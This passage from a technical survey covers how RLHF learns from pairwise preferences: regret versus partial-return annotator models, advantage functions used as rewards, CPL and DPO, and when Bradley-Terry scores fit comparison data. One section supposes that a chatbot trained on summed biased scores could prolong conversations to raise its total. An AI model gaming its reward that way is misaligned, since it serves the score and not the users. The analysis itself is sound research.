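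Noisy labels avoid this problem only if mistakes are common enough to appear in the data. Knox and colleagues simulated ten small grids in which a risky exit gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal chance. They trained each model on 3,000 comparisons from a noisy annotator whose preferences followed that model. The regret learner found a near-optimal policy in all ten grids, and the partial return learner in none. When two options differ by 50 points, an annotator with standard logistic noise picks the worse one less than once in a billion billion comparisons, so these labels were close to noiseless.

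Adding 2 to every reward in the corridor changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. The partial return of every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between clips, and therefore the choice probabilities, stay the same. But the best policy is now to stay away from the door and collect 1 per step forever. The learner cannot determine from comparisons between clips of equal length whether it should reach the door or avoid it, no matter how many comparisons it gets or whether the labels are noisy.

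The shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it then changes every return by the same amount. This is true of a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not of an agent that can finish a job in 5 steps or 50. Earlier work avoided the problem by normalising the learned rewards, penalising large ones, or forcing all episodes to the same length. Each of these conventions picks one of the possible shifts without evidence from the annotator. For example, if normalisation sets the average reward in the corridor to zero, every −1 becomes 0 and the robot has no reason to walk to the door.

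This is compatible with the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, because their proof compares a single step with an empty fragment. A shift of 2 adds 2 to the step and nothing to the empty fragment, so it changes the comparison.

Skalse and colleagues also fix the reward in terminal states at zero, which helps even when clips have the same nominal length. For example, one three-step clip might show the robot stepping from position 1 to the door and then doing nothing for two steps, while another shows it walking from position 3 to the door. The returns are −1 and −3 under the true reward, so the annotator prefers the short walk 88% of the time. Under the shifted reward, the returns are 1 and 3, so the preference reverses. Knox and colleagues used such early-ending clips as a stopgap in their experiments. They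 warn that this assumes people value the time after the end at zero, which may be wrong if finishing early frees the agent for other work.

**Single-step clips.** The discount factor has no effect on the partial return of a single step. In the earlier choice between a direct route that pays 0.5 and a detour that pays 0 and then 1, single-step comparisons could therefore reveal all three rewards but not which route is better. The detour is better if $\gamma=0.9$ and worse if $\gamma=0.4$. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the discount factor. Under the regret model, by contrast, the annotator's answers about the first step depend on $\gamma$, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ do.

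### The delivery study

In the delivery game, a van moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 on a white road and 2 on brick. A coin in a cell adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but a coin at best cancels the penalty for the move, so driving in circles never increases the reward. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route.

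Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them $5. The instructions described the rewards as dollar amounts. Each person drove the van on practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time, played two episodes on the real map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. For each pair, participants could choose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

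They also removed 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels. Neither filter obviously favours one model, since both models heavily penalise hitting a sheep. But the results come from people who understood a reward function the experimenters had just taught them, so the study is evidence about how people turn a known reward into preferences. It cannot show that annotators in other settings have a reward function in mind.

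Knox and colleagues fitted the scale of the rewards on nine tenths of the labels, measured the average cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. The last column below converts the loss into the probability that the model gave to a typical label.

| Model | Loss on held-out labels | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
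| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model predicted people's preferences better, but neither model predicted them well, partly because any model's loss is at least 0.693 on a pair labeled "same". The gap between the models also depends on which pairs people compared, and Knox and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models disagree.

The model in the last row of the table has separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. The partial return model corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and the regret model to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, so people departed from both models. They gave almost as much weight as the regret model does to where the van ended up, but only about half as much to where it started, so a clip got some credit for beginning in a good position.

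More direct evidence also suggested that people looked beyond the rewards in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large enough to test.

### From labels to driving

Fitting a reward with the regret model requires the best policy for each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation to find. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a library of policies and calculated how much of each reward component, such as coins or brick, each policy would collect from each state. The value of a policy under a candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value in the library approximates $V^*$. They left out any policy that was optimal for the true reward, because nobody would have one in a real application.

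They then trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it by the true reward, with 0 for random driving and 1 for perfect driving. When they split the labels into sets of about 180 or more, both models always scored above 0.9. With sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model scored above 0.9 more often, but the difference was not statistically significant at 18 labels.

The partial return model did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected extra data to help it. Their first round, with 1,437 labels, had no clips in which the episode ended early. Trained on that round alone, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7. Scores can fall far below zero because a van that never finishes loses reward with each move. Removing just the early-ending clips from the full dataset gave the same two scores. This collapse is expected from the constant-shift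 problem, and it would probably have happened even if people had judged clips by partial return.

Once the early-ending clips are included, the evidence for the regret model is that it makes better predictions and produces better policies from small datasets. Even that advantage may not carry over to other maps. When Knox and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward, they found no significant difference between the models.

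They also ran simulations in which the annotator followed one model and the learner assumed the other. Assuming partial return when the annotator judged regret worked better than assuming regret when the annotator judged partial return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of how the second mismatch can go wrong. In a good state, staying gives a small negative reward and leaving gives zero, but leaving leads to a bad state where every action gives a reward of −1. An annotator who judges single steps by their reward prefers leaving to staying. A learner that treats this preference as a judgment of decision quality concludes that the agent should leave.

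### Did people judge decisions or expected outcomes?

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues collected new labels, mainly to test whether training people or rewording the question makes their choices follow a given model more closely. The control groups received no intervention, so their labels provide a further test of the two models. The table shows how often the noiseless version of each model predicted the choice.

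| Game and question | People | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, "Which shows better behavior?" | 42 | 55.9% | 48.6% |
| Delivery, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 68.8% | 53.7% |
| Delivery, same question, another group | 9 | 69.9% | 54.8% |
| Space travel, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 72.9% | 60.0% |

Regret predicted choices better than partial return in every group, even though the two smaller delivery groups had watched a running score while they practised, which should have drawn their attention to partial return. Still, it mispredicted more than a quarter of the choices in each group. Most of the groups were small, and the two studies share authors and a similar design, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

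Both sets of results come from games in which each move has only one possible outcome. The labels show that people consider where a clip leads. But in such games, regret equals the loss in expected total reward from the start of a clip to its end, so the labels cannot show whether people are judging the decision or the position it produced. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate models when chance plays a part.

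They also built a version of the delivery game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Taking a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from the destination, even if a bad exit makes the outcome worse. They asked ten people "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and another ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they intended as a question about outcomes. Neither wording significantly moved answers towards the model it was meant to favour.

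Later work builds on the idea that annotators look ahead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models that reason in steps, arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by how they imagine it could continue. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. The model assumes only that annotators understand what happens under the policy they are watching, so they don't need to know the best policy.

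Comparing complete episodes avoids much of the problem. The two models then make identical predictions if both episodes start in the same state and involve no chance, as the corridor episodes from position 3 showed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated comparisons of whole trajectories for this reason. Comparing episodes of different lengths also reveals a constant shift. However, a preference between long episodes gives little information about which step made the difference.

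### When the annotator is wrong about the world

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, and that this assumption is less realistic for people with less expertise. In games with chance, the model also assumes that people prefer a good decision to a worse one that turned out well by luck.

Marklund and Van Roy mainly object that the regret model does not separate what people want from what they believe. In their example, a robot on a grid must reach a treasure, with a small penalty for each step. The annotator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A learning algorithm that correctly models the grid as having walls, and treats the annotator as believing the same, can explain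 this preference only by inferring a large reward on the left. With that reward, the robot goes left and stays there.

They propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r_t+V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the annotator's estimate of future reward and may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together. It can separate them because $V$ depends only on the final state, so when two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends on $r$ alone. In the treasure example, the learner assigns a high $V$ to the left edge and leaves the reward there unchanged.

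Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair $(r,V)$ fits all of the annotator's preferences between clips, then $r$ correctly ranks the long-run outcomes. They assume that some reward function expresses what the annotator wants, and that the annotator compares clips by imagining how each would continue under one fixed set of beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, but they must imply that long-run average behaviour does not depend on how a clip begins.

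They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated annotators. Both had the same goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fewer when all the clips ended in the same state. Because the annotators were simulated, the test shows that the method works if people judge by bootstrapped return, but it doesn't show whether people judge that way.

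The next table gives their conclusions about whether a learner with unlimited data learns a reward that matches what the annotator wants. In the rows for regret, the learner knows how the environment really works.

| What the annotator judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
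| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, since it includes partial return as the special case $V=0$. But it does not help when an annotator judges regret with false beliefs, because the mistake then affects the score of every step, not just the final state.

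If the annotator judges by regret and has correct beliefs, a learner that wrongly assumes partial return still succeeds. It learns the optimal advantage, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a policy is trained on that advantage as if it were a reward.

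## An advantage function learned from preferences and used as a reward

The loss that fits a score to comparisons of clips does not contain a reward. It contains some function $g$ of each step, summed over the clip:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau_1} g(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in\tau_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

If annotators judge clips by their summed rewards, the $g$ that fits best is the reward. If they judge clips by regret, it is the optimal advantage, because regret is the negated sum of optimal advantages. The code is the same in both cases, so when annotators judge by regret, a learner that assumes partial return will fit an advantage function, treat it as a reward, and train a policy to maximize its total. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues investigated how much harm this does.

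### An exact advantage keeps the best policies

Suppose first that the fit is perfect, so that $g=A^*$. In every state the best action then has a value of zero and any worse action has a negative value. With $A^*$ as the reward, it takes three steps to find the best policies:

- No step gives a positive reward, so no policy has a return above zero.
- A policy that always takes a zero-valued action has a return of exactly zero. The best achievable return is therefore zero in every state.
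- The Q-function is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is zero. So $Q(s,a)=A^*(s,a)+\gamma\cdot 0=A^*(s,a)$.

When the advantage function is mistaken for a reward, an action is optimal exactly when its advantage is zero. The same actions are optimal under the true reward, so the mistake does not change which policies are best.

Using the advantage function as a reward even removes a problem in the earlier choice between a direct route that gives a reward of 0.5 and a detour that gives 0 and then 1. The better route depended on the discount factor, which could not be inferred from single-step comparisons of reward. An annotator with $\gamma=0.9$ who judges regret gives the detour an advantage of 0 and the direct route −0.4. A learner that uses these advantages as rewards takes the detour whether it plans with $\gamma=0.4$ or any other value.

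Using the advantage as a reward amounts to potential shaping with the optimal values as the potential, so the immediate reward is enough to identify the best action. This speeds up training. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the Q-function by trial and error, in 100 random gridworlds. It learned fastest from the exact advantage, more slowly from an advantage fitted to 100,000 comparisons, and slowest from the true reward. The set-up somewhat favoured the advantage, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantages and started all estimates at zero, which is already the correct value for the best action when the reward is an advantage. However, anyone who has the advantage function can skip this training and take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

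### When the best action's value drifts from zero

One kind of error in a fitted advantage does not shrink with more data. Adding a constant $c$ to the value of every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, as it did for rewards. It also leaves the highest-valued action in each state unchanged, so a greedy policy, which always takes that action, behaves the same. However, a policy chosen to maximize the sum of the values over an episode may behave differently.

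The difference appears in loops, which are sequences of steps that start and end in the same state. If each action has only one possible outcome and $\gamma=1$, a loop has the same total under the exact advantage as under the true reward, because the state values cancel. In the corridor, stepping back from position 2 and returning totals −2 under both. Adding a constant $c$ to the advantage raises the loop's total by $c$ for every step. With $c=1.5$, a step forward is worth 1.5 and a step back from position 2 is worth −0.5, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. A robot trained to maximise the total will go back and forth forever, while a greedy robot still walks straight to the door.

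A negative constant can have the opposite effect. Suppose a patrolling robot earns 1 per step with $\gamma=0.9$, but can leave for good and earn nothing. Patrolling forever is worth 10, so patrolling has an advantage of 0 and leaving −10. With $c=-2$, patrolling forever adds up to −20 and leaving to −12, so the robot leaves.

In practice the error also varies from state to state. Knox and colleagues therefore looked at the loop with the highest total under the fitted function. A policy that maximises the sum will never end the episode if that total is positive, and will end it if the total is negative. They predicted that maximising the sum would do at least as well as acting greedily when this bias towards continuing or ending suited the task, and no better otherwise.

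They tested this in 90 gridworlds of 3 to 10 cells. In 60 of them the best policy ends the episode, and in the other 30 it keeps going forever. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the clip length (one or two steps) and whether the labels were noisy, which gave 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the predicted direction, and in the remaining two both methods were close to optimal.

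The prediction came from a close study of 90 small gridworlds, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new tasks would be. It also offers little practical help, because Knox and colleagues could not explain what makes the best loop's total positive or negative in a given fit. They warn developers not to rely on it.

One remedy is to subtract the highest value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the best action's value is zero again. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small gridworlds, the difference between the two methods disappeared. But they advise against it because it can ruin the result if annotators were actually adding up rewards. In the corridor, it would turn every −1 into 0, as normalising the rewards did in the previous section.

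They prefer to include the early-ending clips from the previous section, in which the robot idles at zero reward after reaching the door. A three-step walk to the door and a one-step walk followed by two idle steps both have zero regret, so an annotator who judges by regret picks each one half the time. Adding a constant $c$ raises the first clip's total by $3c$ and the second's by only $c$, so the fit matches the even split only if $c=0$. As before, the comparison also determines the constant if the annotator judges by summed reward.

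In 30 larger gridworlds, such clips moved the best actions' values closer to zero at every dataset size, but not all the way. Policies that used the fitted advantage as a reward performed poorly without these clips, while greedy policies performed about equally well with or without them.

These results help explain why methods that assume partial return often work even if people judge regret. The opposite mistake can be worse, because if annotators add up rewards and the learner acts greedily on the fitted function, the policy becomes short-sighted. It takes a reward of 0.5 now over 0 followed by 1, much as the agent in Marklund and Van Roy's example leaves a good state. This is a reason to treat the fitted function as a reward when we don't know what annotators judge, provided that the data determine the constant. Knox and colleagues still caution against trusting this blindly, since some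 arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

### Reading chatbot training as advantage learning

A conversation usually has several turns, and an answer affects what the user asks next. Yet the fine-tuning methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 treat each answer as a complete task. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting $\gamma=0$, which ignores every later turn. Knox and colleagues find no justification for this choice in the work they review.

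They point out that the same procedure makes sense if the score is an advantage. Suppose a user reports a bug, and one answer offers a quick patch while another asks which version of the software the user has. An annotator who prefers the question because it will probably lead to a working fix sooner has already taken the later turns into account. The answer with the highest advantage is then the best one for the whole conversation, so future rewards don't need to be added to its score.

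This reading doesn't change the loss, the reward model's architecture, the training code or the trained chatbot, but it matters if a developer wants to add up the scores over the turns of a conversation to train for long-term results. If the score is an advantage plus an unknown constant, adding it up can create the same bias as in the gridworlds. For example, when typical scores are positive, the chatbot gets a higher total by prolonging the conversation. Knox and colleagues recommend using the regret model to fit a reward for several turns. They acknowledge that this is hard for language models because it requires the optimal advantage for a reward that changes at every step of training.

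The experiments all used simulated preferences in gridworlds, so they do not show whether people who compare chatbot answers imagine later turns. An annotator who only checks the facts in each answer fits the reward interpretation just as well.

### Learning the policy without a reward

If preferences reveal an advantage, and an advantage already identifies the best actions, learning a reward is unnecessary. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces CPL, a method that skips this step and fits a policy directly to comparisons.

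It relies on a version of reinforcement learning in which the goal is the reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. If values and advantages include this bonus, the best policy takes each action with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

Hejna and colleagues substitute the second equation into the regret model. With $+$ for the preferred clip and $-$ for the other one, the loss becomes

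$$-\sum\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big).$$

Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected clips. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a clip of the corridor robot taking two steps forward to one of it taking two steps back, and the policy moves forward with the same probability $p$ everywhere. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the loss is lowest when $2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln 9$, which gives $p=0.75$. The annotators' disagreement therefore makes the robot behave randomly, stepping back a quarter of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the odds of stepping forward from 3 to 1 to about 59,000 to 1. If each clip has only one step, both start in the same state, and a penalty for leaving a reference policy replaces the entropy bonus, the loss reduces to that of Direct Preference Optimization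 (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues.

CPL has no free constant because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to one, and adding a constant to their logarithms would break this. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy for the annotators' reward, given a sufficiently flexible policy and unlimited comparisons from annotators who follow the regret model. The learner must also know the annotators' discount factor.

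The CPL paper also proves that, with any amount of data, CPL's policy is optimal for *some* reward. This guarantee is weak, because every policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\alpha\log\pi$. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a similar result for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The numbers that determine such a model's next-token probabilities are always the optimal Q-function for some reward. Neither result shows that the reward is the one people want.

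With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that mostly take actions nobody has judged. If one policy gives the preferred and rejected clips log-probabilities of −1 and −3, and another gives them −5 and −7, the difference is 2 for both, but the second policy puts far more probability on other actions. Hejna and colleagues break such ties by multiplying the rejected clip's total log-probability by a number below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the differences become 0.5 and −1.5, so the first policy has the lower loss.

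The experiments with CPL covered six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, and used clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, first learns a reward under the partial return assumption and then trains a policy on it. With 10,000 comparisons and object positions as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With images as input and equally sparse comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used about a fifth of the parameters.

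In these experiments, a program chose between clips by estimated regret, as CPL assumes. Results on human preferences were mixed. The human data covered simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 judgments per dataset. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against P-IQL's 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences did not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

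Later work suggests that CPL also depends heavily on which policy produced the clips. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that the optimal advantage treats every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it. They replace $V^*-Q^*$ with $V^*-Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip, so that regret also includes the poor moves this policy is likely to make later. This requires knowing or guessing which policy produced each clip.

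When Cho and colleagues reused the original data, their results for CPL were close to the published ones on five of the six robot-arm tasks, and their own method, PPL, did about as well as CPL. They then generated new clips with noisier labels. In half of the datasets, the clips came from a mix of weaker and stronger policies. The table shows success rates, in percent, for picking an object out of a bin, with every pair of clips compared.

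| Method | Clips from similar policies | Clips from mixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL (learns a reward) | 62.0 | 51.2 |
| CPL | 22.7 | 1.2 |
| PPL | 83.5 | 59.7 |

This was an extreme case, but P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and PPL beat P-IQL in 14. The labels again came from estimated regret, so P-IQL was mistakenly using a learned advantage function as a reward, which CPL avoids doing. Evidently, even if one function is the right one to learn, an algorithm that learns it may not perform best with limited, noisy data.

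*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts the PPL idea to chatbots. A small Qwen3 model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 55% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, compared with 33% after DPO. KTO, a method that borrows its model of human judgment from behavioural economics, reached 52% and beat the regret-based method on some other tests. The regret-based method also beat DPO on most mathematics tests. The mathematics training data simply marked correct solutions as preferred to incorrect ones, so a better model of how people judge cannot explain that gain.

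Two other successors are *SP3O* and *PAWS*. *SP3O*, whose preference model appeared in the previous section, also does without a learned reward. It shows each pair of clips to several annotators, converts the share who prefer one clip into a difference in return between the clips, and uses that difference to adjust the policy. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that values for single steps are unreliable when people have only compared whole segments, and they update the policy with advantages for whole segments. CPL itself is still used. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version with a reference policy. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that treating the advantage as a reward would lead to an equivalent policy, but uses CPL to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

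### When a shortcut closes

All of this assumes that the policy will run in the environment where the annotators judged it. An advantage measures how good an action is given where it leads, so it can be badly wrong in an environment where the same action leads somewhere else.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps through a door or in three steps by a detour, with a reward of −1 per step. Heading for the door has an advantage of 0, and starting on the detour has an advantage of −1. Then someone locks the door, so trying it leaves the robot where it is.

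| Plan once the door is locked | Total true reward | Total of the old advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying the door | −1 per attempt, without end | 0 |
| Take the detour | −3 | −1 |

A robot that retrains on the true reward takes the detour, but one that retrains on the old advantages pushes at the locked door forever, as does a greedy robot. More training in the new environment does not help, because the advantages themselves are wrong.

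This failure happens because the learned function depends only on the state and the action, so the old outcome is built into its value. While the door was open, trying it always had the same result, so no one could tell from the data which part of the value came from the action and which from the place it led to. Potential shaping does not by itself cause the failure. If the robot computed the shaped reward from the state it actually reached, a failed attempt at the door would give $-1+V^*(\text{start})-V^*(\text{start})=-1$, and the robot would soon prefer the detour.

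Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with rewards learned from expert demonstrations rather than comparisons. They showed that if the learned reward can depend on both state and action, their method recovers the expert's advantage, which they describe as "heavily entangled" with the environment. In their first test, which used random environments with 16 states, they changed where the actions led. A policy trained with the advantage as its reward then did only slightly better than acting at random.

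In a second test, a simulated agent had to get around a wall in a maze. The way around was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Rewards that depended on both state and action led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked. Fu and colleagues also trained a version whose reward could depend only on the state, and only that version reached the goal consistently. In a third test, they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. With a state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl using its hind legs. With the alternatives, it did not move forward.

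The restriction works because a function of the state alone cannot score one action above another in the same state. Fu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how states connect, such a function recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state. A state-only function would misrepresent a task in which some actions use more fuel than others. Any reward meant for use in new environments needs some assumption like this about its form. In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues could test their learned rewards on 100 new maps because those rewards were weights on features such as coins and roadblocks, not values for particular moves in particular cells.

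## Comparison data that no single score generated

The annotators discussed so far all judge a specific quantity, such as reward or regret, with a known kind of noise. With a real dataset, nobody knows whether such a quantity exists. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore start from the data and ask when any score can describe them.

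### When a score can represent the data

A preference dataset lists prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Let $f_x(y,y')$ be how often, in unlimited data from the same source, prompt $x$ comes with $y$ as the chosen answer and $y'$ as the rejected one. The share of comparisons between the two that $y$ wins is

$$\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{f_x(y,y')}{f_x(y,y')+f_x(y',y)}.$$

These win rates exist for any dataset, whatever process chose the answers. A Bradley-Terry score represents them if $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ for every pair in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such a score exists exactly when each answer has a positive number $h_x(y)$ with

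$$\frac{f_x(y,y')}{f_x(y',y)}=\frac{h_x(y)}{h_x(y')}.$$

The left side is the odds that $y$ beats $y'$, and the score is $\log h$. The odds must therefore multiply along a chain, so two preferences of 80% implied a third of 94% in the example about the president. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 85% of the time, the majorities still rank A above B and B above C, but no Bradley-Terry score fits all three rates.

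The condition matters only when the compared pairs form a closed loop, as these three do. In most reward-modelling datasets each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are no loops. A separate score for each answer could then match any win rates strictly between 0 and 1. Such data cannot contradict the Bradley-Terry model unless we also assume that the scores of different answers are related in some way, for example through their features.

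Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how a dataset comes about. Suppose the chosen answer comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected answer comes independently from another distribution $p_-$. The Bradley-Terry model then represents the data exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Conversely, for any win rates that the model can represent, some process of this kind would produce the same rates.

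No single score generates the comparisons when developers take the chosen answers from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weak one. Suppose the strong model adds a caveat to 30% of its answers and the weak model to 10%, and that answers differ in no other way. An answer with a caveat then has a score of $\ln(0.3/0.1)=1.10$, and one without has $\ln(0.7/0.9)=-0.25$. These scores predict that when only one answer in a pair has a caveat, it is the chosen one 79% of the time, which matches the data. The score measures how much more often the strong model writes such answers than the weak one does. It fits perfectly even though nobody preferred either answer, so a perfect fit is not evidence that anyone has a utility.

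Independence is less plausible when someone writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data, but some datasets without independence still have win rates that a score can represent. They add that independence is hard to test for in data as complex as text.

### What training finds when no score fits

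An algorithm can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss whether or not any score fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals

$$C+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the score. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted win rate for a pair is from the actual one. The average gives each pair a weight proportional to how often the data compare it. Training therefore finds the closest win rates that a score can represent, which mathematicians call a projection. (A policy that cannot express every score adds a further projection, which a later section covers.) Which win rates count as closest depends on which pairs someone chose to compare.

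Pukdee and colleagues checked this with 16 artificial items and a known score. They generated one set of comparisons from that score and another from win rates that no score can exactly reproduce. The known score gives the closest possible match to those win rates. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were typically within 0.10 of the known score in the first case and 0.07 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the predicted win rates were off by 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. A developer therefore cannot conclude that the data came from a score just because the fitted score stabilizes as data accumulate.

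The errors are much larger when preferences form a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) that cycles can arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. An annotator who picks the answer that is better on two of the three attributes prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites May (1954) for the point that human preferences need not be transitive.

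Suppose each of these preferences holds 90% of the time and the data contain all three pairs equally often. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three equal scores. These scores predict an even split for every pair, with an average loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. A model that predicted 90% for each preference would have an average loss of $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.325$.

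If the data almost never compare C with A, the score can fit the other two pairs nearly perfectly, with a gap of $\ln 9\approx 2.20$ for each. The gaps add up to 4.39 between A and C, so the score predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while the true rate is 10%. The next table shows how the fit changes with the share of comparisons between C and A when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

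| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Predicted rate of A beating C | Ranking by score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 98.8% | A, B, C |
| A tenth as many | 95% | A, B, C |
| Half as many | 70% | A, B, C |
| Equally many | 50% | All tied |
| Twice as many | 34% | C, B, A |

Whoever selects the pairs can therefore reverse the whole ranking. In the first row, testing the score on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem, because those comparisons almost never include C against A either, so the average loss stays close to the attainable 0.325.

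Real datasets also differ in which comparisons they cover. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity, which is low when two candidate scores can nearly agree on every training pair and still disagree about the test answers. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The margin in the table is the size of the gaps between learned scores.

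| Training data | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity and accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both good connectivity and large margins, because UltraFeedback had higher accuracy than SHP despite having lower connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish this. The test labels also came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

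### Is the right order enough?

A developer might not care that the predicted win rates are wrong. Sun and colleagues argued in 2024 that a reward model only needs order consistency, and the conference version of their paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, develops the case. Their condition is that for any two prompt-answer pairs,

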